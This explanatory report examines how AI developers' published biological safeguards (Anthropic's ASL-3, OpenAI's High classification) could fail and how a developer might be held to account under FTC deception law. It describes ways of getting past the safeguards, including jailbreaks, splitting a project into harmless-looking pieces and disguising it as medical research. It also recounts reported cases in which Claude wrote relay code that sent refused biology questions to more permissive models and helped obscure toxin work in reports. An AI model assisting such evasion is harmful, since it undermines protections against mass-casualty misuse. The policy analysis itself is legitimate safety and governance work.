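# Accountability when a biological incident follows an AI developer's declared safeguards

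## What have AI developers declared about their biological safeguards?

Large language models are AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that learn from large amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language. Since 2025, leading developers of these models have said publicly that their products may help people make biological weapons, and have described the protections they apply in response. A company's declared safeguards are the protections it describes in public. They matter for accountability because they leave a written record. If someone used a model to plan or carry out an attack with a pathogen (a disease-causing organism) or a toxin, victims, regulators and investors could compare that record with what happened. There is no publicly established case of a biological attack that relied on such a model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both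 published long, detailed declarations.

In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic addressed doubts that a program that writes text could help someone make a biological weapon. It argued that someone trying to work with a pathogen using only the internet finds contradictory instructions and can't learn from a web page why their experiment failed. A capable model can identify reliable sources, supply practical knowledge that is rarely published, and help the user through successive problems. Anthropic put biology ahead of other dangers because a virus can spread far beyond its first target and because the materials have become easier to get, with cheaper made-to-order DNA, standard reagent kits and common laboratory machines. Models had also begun to do well on specialist tests. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors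 Create Bioweapons*, recalls an April 2025 study in which OpenAI's GPT-4o outperformed most human virologists on virology and laboratory protocol questions.

Uplift is the extra success a person has with a model's help compared with other sources such as a web search, and exam results do not measure it directly. Anthropic measured uplift by giving participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts marked the plans, and people with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. The trial did not test whether participants could carry out their plans. In a 2024 laboratory pilot using fairly basic procedures, Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, though everyone did surprisingly well, including those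 with only the internet. It took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many suppose, but the pilot had only eight participants, too few to settle the matter.

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists biological and chemical capabilities among three areas the company tracks. Both policies set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards. Each company writes its own policy, runs the tests (often with outside experts) and decides whether a model has reached a threshold.

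### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which sets stricter standards for deployment (what users can get out of a model) and security (how hard the model is to steal). The relevant threshold was CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, make or use such weapons.

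Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without claiming that the model had reached the capability threshold that requires them. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better on weapons-related tests than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. As a result, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. The company continued testing and left open a return to ASL-2, its ordinary level of protection. In its public announcement, it wrote that it might "remove or adjust" the new measures if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

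Anthropic was open about the narrow scope of its protections. It expected an attacker without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it aimed the protections at long, step-by-step help. They did not target single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of a nerve agent. They also did not target many jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's restrictions. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions. Although ASL-3 concerns four classes of weapon, the new filters at first covered only biological weapons.

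Those filters are classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers in real time and block the dangerous ones. To build them, Anthropic wrote a list of prohibited, borderline and clearly harmless uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. Slower and more accurate classifiers review conversations afterwards, which is too late to stop an answer but may reveal a jailbreak. The company also paid outside researchers to report universal jailbreaks, at $1,500 to $26,000 each according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). It hired firms to watch forums and black markets, and it expected to be able to fix many weaknesses within one to ten days.

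Anthropic lifts the filter for some customers whose legitimate work requires it. It first manually checks the organisation, its information security and its record of following the usage policy. It can switch the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse.

The security half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model without any filter. Anthropic counted more than 100 new controls, including one that requires a second person to approve an employee's access to the weights and another that limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The standard does not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or by insiders who already have access to the weights.

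Anthropic's policy calls for measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability. In its safeguards report, Anthropic conceded that this could be read to require defences that never fail, or defences against every route to harm, but it rejected both readings. It interpreted the standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely routes, and it counted as harm only what a capable model adds to the tools an attacker had in 2023. Anthropic also said that its protection is weaker against people who need only a little guidance and against kinds of weapon it did not focus on.

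The test results support "significant obstacles" but no stronger claim. In a public challenge to an earlier set of classifiers, 339 people got past the filter on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them got through all eight, each taking an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic warned, however, that the classifiers it later deployed were smaller and blocked fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to get past. Testers had also found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which the company said it had fixes.

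### OpenAI's High classification

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. It reserves a higher level, Critical, for models that could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm.

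In its June post, OpenAI said it trained its models to refuse weapons requests and to answer dual-use questions, which can serve both science and harm, only in general terms. It also said that monitors blocked suspicious answers in all products using its most advanced models, and that human reviewers could suspend accounts and, in egregious cases, notify the police. Biologists worked with specialists in breaking safeguards to attack the system (red-teaming), and further controls protected the model weights. The company wrote that it would not be acceptable to wait for a biological event before deciding how much protection was enough. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), OpenAI thought its safeguards needed "near perfection", with human monitors quick enough to stop whatever slipped past the automatic ones.

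On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, OpenAI treated the launch as High while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its earlier models were already close to the High threshold, and it reasoned that several small gains could together push a model over it.

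The evidence was mixed. On ten very hard biology questions that require searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, it did worse than the median PhD scientist. Experts OpenAI invited to try it expected it to greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience. They thought beginners would still need practical skill, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave the same reason for caution in remarks that Fortune (2025) reported, and a colleague thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the safeguards.

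OpenAI designed its safeguards around a threat model with two main routes to harm: novices who obtain or make known biological agents and release them, and experts who use the model to do the same or to modify those agents. The company trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added two automatic checks. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then blocks any answer it judges would give real help with a weapon or with high-risk research. Staff and automated systems also scan accounts and ban users. OpenAI offered rewards for jailbreak reports and was preparing a "trusted access" programme to give vetted institutions detailed dual-use answers, but still no help with weapons.

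OpenAI concluded that, with its safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model", a much stronger claim than Anthropic's. Its figures for the separate layers are more modest. On its own, the model responded safely to 88% of difficult prompts that biologists had written to defeat it. The reasoning monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately hard set. The layers together should fail less often than any one of them, at least if no single trick defeats them all. Yet OpenAI also addresses the case in which every layer fails, and undertakes to catch the user through enforcement before severe harm follows. An outsider can't work out how often every layer would fail, because the full assessment is internal and the card gives only a summary.

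The security controls are even harder to check. A critic who runs a website on developers' safety claims complained in *ChatGPT Agent* that OpenAI had not said whether it met its own High security standard, and that the standard was too vague for any outsider to disprove a claim that it had been met.

OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary classification in August 2025, again without definitive evidence. The company can change such a classification itself. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn.

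### The declarations in late 2026

Anthropic now has separate thresholds for help with existing chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and help with novel ones (CB-2). OpenAI makes a similar distinction between its High threshold, which is about widening known routes to harm, and its Critical threshold, which is about creating new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, further revises the threshold for novel weapons.

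The products have changed more than the thresholds. In November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model, Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks and pass them to another model, Opus 5. Mythos has fewer safeguards for life-sciences work, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* also notes. Laboratories apply for it through a verification programme.

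Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic changed its public filter to cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85%. The change was meant to reduce false alarms, and the filter still barred work such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 brought about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, and the company says its safeguards are as robust as before. A count of blocked requests can't confirm or refute that claim, because it doesn't separate dangerous requests from harmless ones.

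OpenAI has a similar arrangement. GPT-Rosalind-6, launched on 30 October 2026, has the same weights as its flagship GPT-6 Astra but looser limits on what it will answer, and only organisations that OpenAI approves can use it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it refused 9.4% of the questions in a test of hazardous biological knowledge, while Astra refused 29.2%. Applicants must show a legitimate life-sciences mission, a credible use and control over who has access. OpenAI says the model still refuses requests for help with weapons.

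OpenAI's grounds for the High rating have also changed. In 2025 the company rated ChatGPT agent High as a precaution. For Rosalind-6, it estimated what the model could do without its safety training by counting each refusal on the same test as a correct answer. This gave a score of 85%, above the indicative High threshold of 80%, and the model passed the threshold on three of four tests. Infobae also reports OpenAI's caution that such tests measure particular skills, not the whole ability to cause biological harm.

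The phrase "the model's safeguards" is therefore no longer precise. The same weights may sit behind a strict filter for one customer and a loose one for another, and the filter may change within months. After an incident, investigators would first need to establish which version the person used, on what terms and on what date. The governing documents are also changing. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to match its practices to new rules in California and the European Union. In August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

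Other developers have declared less, and some nothing. Anthropic reviewed the published frameworks that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had collected by July 2025, and found some reference to biological risk in every one. But a reference may be a single line, and the review couldn't cover companies that haven't published a framework. Anthropic acknowledges in its own standard that if anyone can download a model's weights, further training can probably strip its safeguards, so it might never pass the required tests. The developer of such a model can describe how it trained and tested the model, but can't truthfully declare that a classifier screens every conversation, because many conversations take place on other people's computers.

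### Four kinds of statement

Developers' declarations include several kinds of statement, and an incident would bear on each differently. The simplest describe measures in place. OpenAI wrote that its two automatic checks run "for all Agent traffic", and logs could show whether they did on a given day. Such statements can be untrue without anyone outside the company noticing. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

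A promise concerns what the company will do later. OpenAI wrote that if a model reaches High, "we won't release it until we're confident the risks have been sufficiently mitigated". Because the condition is OpenAI's own confidence, the company would break this promise if it released a model it had doubts about, but not if it was confident and turned out to be wrong.

OpenAI's statement that users "cannot cause severe harm" is a forecast about what unknown people will fail to do, though it is worded as a fact. A single attack along one of the described pathways could prove it wrong, but would not show that anyone at OpenAI disbelieved it in July 2025. Anthropic was more guarded, calling several routes around its safeguards "unlikely" and admitting uncertainty about how the threats compare.

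General assurances commit a company to almost nothing. OpenAI wrote in a June 2025 post, "We take misuse related to biological risk seriously", but that sentence contains no measure, date or result that anyone could test it against.

Many passages combine several kinds of statement. OpenAI's High rating for ChatGPT agent was a tentative judgement, but it came with a factual claim that the company had switched on the matching safeguards. Someone could accept the rating as sensible and still show that a listed safeguard was not running.

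## In what ways could an incident occur despite the safeguards?

An attack in which a model helped would not by itself prove that the developer had said anything untrue. The declaration might be false (it described a protection that didn't exist), broken (the company failed to do something it had promised), or true but insufficient (the safeguards worked as described and the harm happened anyway). Which applies depends on how the attacker got the help, and there are six main routes.

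### Six routes to harm

A user may evade the safeguard, for example by jailbreaking the model, splitting a project into harmless-looking pieces, or presenting it as medical research. If this succeeded even once, Anthropic's claim of "significant obstacles" would be true but insufficient, while OpenAI's claim of "cannot cause severe harm" would be false.

Evading safeguards does not seem very hard, at least outside biology. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, tried to get help with planning attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators met safeguards on all four but still got usable information from each in under 12 hours. The scenarios involved a bomb and an attack on the power grid, so the result provides little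 evidence about classifiers built for biology. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. GAO did not measure whether the chatbots were faster than an ordinary web search, an objection from Anthropic that IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) also reports.

A safeguard may also not cover the model, customer or platform that the attacker used. If the developer had declared which models and customers the safeguard covered, the declaration would be true, but the safeguard would have been insufficient. A single gap would make the declaration false if the developer had claimed to cover everything, as OpenAI did in June 2025 for all products using its most advanced models.

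Sometimes the developer itself switches off or weakens a safeguard. For the company, this is the worst way for an incident to happen, because a statement that a classifier screens every conversation is false whenever the classifier isn't running, even if the lapse was an accident. If the company had promised to keep the classifier running, it has also broken that promise. The exact wording would still matter. Anthropic's 133 million unfiltered exchanges were with contractors, so a claim about public users wouldn't cover them. Loosening a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, need not make a declaration false if the company updates its description at the same time.

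The developer may have wrongly judged the model to be below a capability threshold, and so never applied the stronger protections. Its declaration would usually be neither false nor broken, because it tested the model and acted on the result as promised. This changes if the company had made its own confidence a condition of release, as OpenAI did, and staff doubted the result. Tests can understate or overstate what a model can do. Homeland Security News Wire summarises an analysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute, of a 2025 laboratory trial in which the models often gave participants incorrect advice. High scores on written tests may therefore overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the laboratory.

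Someone may steal the model's weights. If the thief were a state programme or insider outside the scope of Anthropic's security standard, the declaration would be true, but the safeguards would have been insufficient to prevent the theft. If an ordinary criminal gang stole the weights, investigators would ask whether the controls Anthropic listed were in place.

A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accuses seven China-based laboratories of doing this covertly and on a large scale. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can help people reach dangerous capabilities, including biological ones, even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects. Claude's safeguards do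 not carry over to the copy, but a statement about protecting the weights stays literally true because they never leave Anthropic. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the FBI and two other US agencies made similar accusations that week, and that China's Commerce Ministry called them groundless.

Finally, the safeguard may work and the user may go to another developer's model. The first developer's declaration would be true, and its record of the refusal might be the best evidence of what the user wanted. Attention would move to the second developer, which may have declared much less.

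### Anthropic's five biological cases

The closest real events are five cases in the same September report, which covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In each, scientists used Claude, or tried to, for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and said it did not assert that they intended harm. Nobody has reported an attack or a plot connected with any of the cases, so none is a biological incident, but they do show some of the six routes in use. In all five, someone had evaded Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries, which is a separate control from the biology classifier.

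In May 2026 the classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The research was on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute, so Anthropic looked further. It found that the requests would normally have come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. The platform hid its users' location and used a zero-data-retention service, in which the AI provider does not keep the content of conversations. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model.

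Up to this point the case belongs to the last route, because the safeguard held and the platform was ready to use other models. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the operator had described the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also gave editorial help with material from the chikungunya project, which by then described the changes to the virus as losses of function. This later phase was evasion, and it suggests that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. Anthropic's declaration was insufficient, though it was true, since it had never claimed to stop every disguised request.

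The second case involved a researcher who spent several weeks, and thousands of messages, planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher did all of this on two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had released both under ASL-2, without the ASL-3 protections it gave Opus 4, and describes them in its report as less safeguarded. Even on the stronger models of 2025, the safeguards aimed mainly to stop novices recreating known weapons, rather than trained scientists designing new experiments. This was a gap in coverage. Anthropic had not said that ASL-3 covered Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5, so its declaration was again true but insufficient.

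Anthropic interprets the case more favourably, as a sign that its classifiers push such researchers onto models that can help them less. This is plausible, but the report doesn't describe this researcher being blocked on a stronger model, so price or habit could also explain the choice of a weaker one. Anthropic calls the help mainly clerical, though it included designing studies and prioritising experiments. It bases its estimate that the uplift was limited on its own reading of the conversations and its knowledge of the two models' abilities. If the estimate is wrong, the case is also an example of a misjudged threshold.

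The third case suggests that weak models were not the only ones exposed. A customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The application came from a state-associated laboratory and concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic protects this model with a classifier, which was running but did not block the request because the work focused on weakening a virus. Anthropic acknowledges that the same knowledge could help someone trying to preserve or strengthen the traits the experiments would remove. Whether this counts as a gap in coverage or as evasion depends on the customer's intent, which Anthropic does not know.

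The last two cases, on venoms and toxins, involved work that Anthropic had chosen not to cover. One researcher, whose stated goal was new painkillers, built an atlas of venom molecules and a system for optimising them. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic says the work went "largely unimpeded" because the classifier is meant to stop novices from obtaining known weapons of catastrophic potential, while these were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic closed the accounts for using Claude from a region it does not serve. A researcher doing the same work from a permitted country would not have broken that rule.

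The five cases are only a selection, and none involved stolen weights or, as far as Anthropic reports, a safeguard that it had switched off. In a review of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, Anthropic found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described all 35 as potentially concerning. Anthropic did not say how many were, so the figure can't show how often dangerous work gets through. It concluded that a classifier can't reliably tell good intentions from bad in highly technical fields, and that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only to vetted users.

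### What officials and the press did next

Many headlines said Anthropic had "blocked" the work. Anthropic did block accounts after the fact, but its report describes the classifier itself stopping requests in only one of the five cases. Leong (2026) went further in both the title and the text of *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, writing that Anthropic had deliberately confined suspicious accounts to weaker models. Anthropic's report does not claim this. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* took a sentence Anthropic had written about the limits of laboratory evaluations and applied it to the five cases. After a real incident, many people would know a company's declarations mainly through summaries like these.

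Two former US officials read the report before its release. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, who thought it showed "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work and wanted only trusted researchers to have access to such capable models. Susan Monarez, who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought it gave real-world support to fears that bad actors would use AI covertly. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more cautious than Weber and said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

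Scientists disagreed about how much the cases mattered. Wain-Hobson's essay *Anthropic Park 2*, which is hostile to risky virology, collects their comments. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, said it was impossible to determine any link to a state weapons programme without more context, such as the researchers' publications and funding. The virologist Marc Eloit had seen no example of work that scientists couldn't have done without AI, although he thought AI made the methods accessible to more people. One scientist worried that companies could now decide for themselves which research is too dangerous and shut it down. Wain-Hobson replies that honest researchers don't usually hide who they are. That is a fair point about trust, but people in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve have to hide their location to use Claude, whatever they are studying.

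The cases were a small part of a busy week in Congress. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who objected that the country was relying on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily. He was already sponsoring a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports that most of the other calls for regulation responded to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on the day Anthropic's report came out, but it was about OpenAI's agents hacking another company, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*.

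Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the British government set up an AI Biosecurity Lab that autumn with £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of the lab's job is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The article does not present the lab as a response to the five cases.

### Who would know if the company said nothing?

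Anthropic published these cases by choice, and it had reasons to want a good reception. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that the company planned to list its shares that autumn. Anthropic's web page *Threat Intelligence* says the company shares what it learns with governments, partners and the public "when relevant", and Anthropic judges what is relevant. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. Some frontier AI laws require developers to report certain incidents, but the public depends on the company's willingness to disclose anything short of those.

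The developer may not know either, because it may have no stored conversations to examine when a customer has a zero-data-retention arrangement. The users of the chikungunya platform kept reaching Claude through such partners after the bans. Companies can also fail to notice misuse in the conversations they do store. In the GAO tests, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault, as IBTimes UK reports. When people run a model on their own computers, the developer has no records of the conversations.

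People outside the developer may learn of a case by accident. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* describes a lawsuit in which James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him with a plant toxin. He says he discovered the plan through a handwritten note that listed substances and doses and included a reminder to clear the conversations. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to the police. Prosecutors charged his wife with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. The court hearing the lawsuit has yet to decide what part, if any, the chatbot played. An alleged household poisoning is much smaller than the mass harm that biological safeguards are meant to prevent, but this one became public because Gates survived and found the note, without any announcement from OpenAI.

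A larger attack might leave investigators with less evidence. In a paper summarised by Homeland Security News Wire, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US policy group, says that methods of tracing biological attacks have improved since the anthrax letters of 2001 but that the country is still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next one. If investigators can't identify a suspect, they have no computer to search and no account to ask a developer about. The model's role might then become known only if the developer found evidence of it in its own records and chose to report it or was required to.

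## Could a developer be held to have misled the public?

Investigators might connect an attack with a model and find that the developer's declaration was wrong. In the United States, the law that deals most directly with untrue company statements is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, enforces it. In comments sent to the agency in 2026, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a policy research centre, set out the three elements of deception. A company's representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers, which the FTC judges from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

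The FTC does not have to prove some things that a private plaintiff might. It need not show that a statement deceived any particular consumer, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted in its comments. Sayyed (2026), writing for the think tank TechFreedom, adds that a company's motive is irrelevant, so a developer that exaggerated its safeguards to calm a worried public would face the same legal risk as one that did it to sell subscriptions. Sayyed also endorses the FTC's substantiation doctrine, under which a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim when making it. A developer could therefore break the law by claiming more than its evidence supported, even if nobody could prove the claim false.

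### Four statements under the test

OpenAI's statement that its two automatic biology checks run "for all Agent traffic" is the best candidate for a deception case because it describes a present fact without qualification. If OpenAI had exempted some users, or the checks had failed for weeks, the statement would have misled a reasonable reader.

OpenAI would do better to contest materiality. The FTC often presumes that express claims are material, as ICLE acknowledges. But people use an agent to book travel or build spreadsheets, and a biology filter doesn't help them. For a scientist whose harmless questions it blocks, the filter is a drawback. On the other hand, a school or an employer might choose a supplier because it seems responsible, and a company that publishes long accounts of its safeguards will struggle to argue that its customers don't care about them. The presumption would probably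 hold for a claim this specific, though the case for materiality is weaker than it would be for a safeguard that protects the buyer.

OpenAI's promise not to release a High model "until we're confident the risks have been sufficiently mitigated" is harder to challenge, because an incident alone would not break it. The FTC would need internal evidence that the company had doubts when it released the model, such as test results that alarmed staff or objections that managers overruled. It could also argue that the promise implies the confidence is based on a serious assessment. A company that released a model after a token review might have misled people even if its executives were confident.

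After an attack, the sentence most open to challenge would be OpenAI's conclusion that "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". OpenAI would point out that the sentence covers only those pathways and appears beside a discussion of what happens if every layer of safeguards fails, and would add that the legal test is what it knew in July 2025. That second defence is risky under the substantiation doctrine, because OpenAI's published figures for the separate layers fall well short of 100% and so don't support the word "cannot" by themselves. Its unpublished assessment might, and a case would probably depend more on that document than on the attack.

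A legal claim based on the statement "We take misuse related to biological risk seriously" would almost certainly fail. Lawyers call such language puffery, meaning praise too vague for anyone to rely on. ICLE places Grok's description of itself as a "truth-seeking AI companion" close to that category. A vague assurance may still matter when it appears beside concrete statements, because the FTC looks at the overall impression.

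Anthropic's more cautious declaration would be harder to challenge as misleading. If someone who needed only a little guidance got past a working filter, Anthropic could answer that it had told the public this might happen. A true but insufficient declaration would rarely be deceptive, however bad the outcome.

### Are voluntary commitments already enforceable?

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments on AI at the White House, including a pledge to test their systems for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Advocacy groups and members of Congress welcomed the commitments but wanted something enforceable. Four days later the law firm Kelley Drye wrote in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't “Just Voluntary”* (2023) that the FTC could already enforce them.

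Kelley Drye argued that a voluntary commitment becomes a representation like any other once a company announces it to the public, and that a blog post or speech can mislead as well as an advertisement can. The FTC had already brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States, which were also voluntary. Kelley Drye accepted that the AI companies had left themselves room with words like "prioritizing", but answered that the FTC considers the overall message an ordinary consumer would take away and does not read the text as a contracts lawyer would. The states have nearly identical powers under their own consumer laws.

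Kelley Drye also conceded that many of the principles were vague or concerned the future, and that most of the FTC's privacy cases had ended in settlements. The second concession matters because the terms a company accepted to end a case don't establish how a judge would have ruled.

ICLE doubts that developers' statements give the FTC much basis for a deception claim. It reviewed the terms and policies of six providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that all six warn users that answers may be inaccurate and none promises perfect accuracy. In its view, a few broad marketing claims are unlikely to outweigh such specific warnings, so a reasonable consumer would not feel misled. ICLE accepts that terms of service can't always cure a deceptive claim, but it wants the FTC to be slow to infer what consumers expect in a new and fast-changing market.

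The two positions differ mainly over implied claims. ICLE accepts that the FTC may investigate whether providers honour their concrete representations. It was also writing about accuracy and political neutrality, and a warning that a chatbot makes mistakes doesn't qualify a statement that a filter screens every conversation. Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections in a short public post and set out their limits at length in a technical report. If the reasonable consumer reads only the announcement, Kelley Drye's approach gives the FTC considerable scope to allege deception. If that consumer also knows the report's caveats, most implied claims disappear.

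### Hotels, school scanners and a messaging app

Older FTC cases show how this works when a promise of protection fails. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009. They took payment card details from more than 600,000 accounts, which led to over $10 million in fraudulent charges. In its privacy policy, Wyndham had told guests that it used standard industry protections, including encryption and firewalls, but that security could not be guaranteed.

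The FTC sued Wyndham in 2012, alleging that its policy was deceptive because it described protections that guests weren't getting. The FTC did not rely on the thefts alone, and alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls where it needed them. Wyndham's general warning would have been little help against those allegations. Similarly, Anthropic's admission that some jailbreaks will succeed would not excuse it if a classifier it had described as running was switched off.

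A federal trial judge refused to dismiss the FTC's case against Wyndham. Wyndham's appeal concerned the FTC's separate claim that its poor security was unfair to customers, whatever its policy said, and in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit sided with the FTC. Wyndham had argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals have victimised the business itself. The court rejected this because a company can be responsible for harm it could foresee, even if somebody else is the more immediate cause. The repeated break-ins counted against Wyndham. A developer that had received several reports of the same jailbreak and left it open would be in a similar position.

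Wyndham settled later in 2015, accepting security duties and audits for up to 20 years but paying no fine. No court gave a final ruling on whether its privacy policy was deceptive, so the case is stronger authority on unfairness than on deception.

The FTC's 2024 case against Evolv Technologies is closer to biological safeguards, because Evolv sold protection against violence. Its scanners used AI to check people walking through a gate for weapons, and it said they were in more than 800 schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. In October 2022 one school's scanners missed a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student. When the school raised the sensitivity, about half of the alarms were false. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The order bars unsupported claims about the scanners and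 gave some schools the right to cancel their contracts. Sayyed treats Evolv as an ordinary deception case, in which a company makes claims about its system without evidence to support them.

In Evolv, the school that bought the scanner and the student who was hurt were different parties. The FTC didn't have to show that the student had read Evolv's advertising, only that the claims were likely to mislead the schools. But the remedy went to the schools, and the order gave the injured student nothing. The victims of a biological incident would be even further removed from the buyers. Materiality would also be a problem again, because schools buy scanners to find weapons, while hardly anyone buys a chatbot for its biology filter.

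A third case, which FTC staff described in a post soon after the Evolv settlement, is closer still to one about a classifier. In 2024 the agency acted against NGL Labs, which made an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, partly over claims about AI content moderation that it alleged were deceptive. Claims that AI screens out bullying messages raise much the same issues of proof as claims that it screens out weapons requests. However, staff also wrote in the post that "speculation about human extinction is well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns". A real attack would not be speculation, but the remark suggests that the agency had little experience of judging biological safety claims.

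### Victims who relied on nothing

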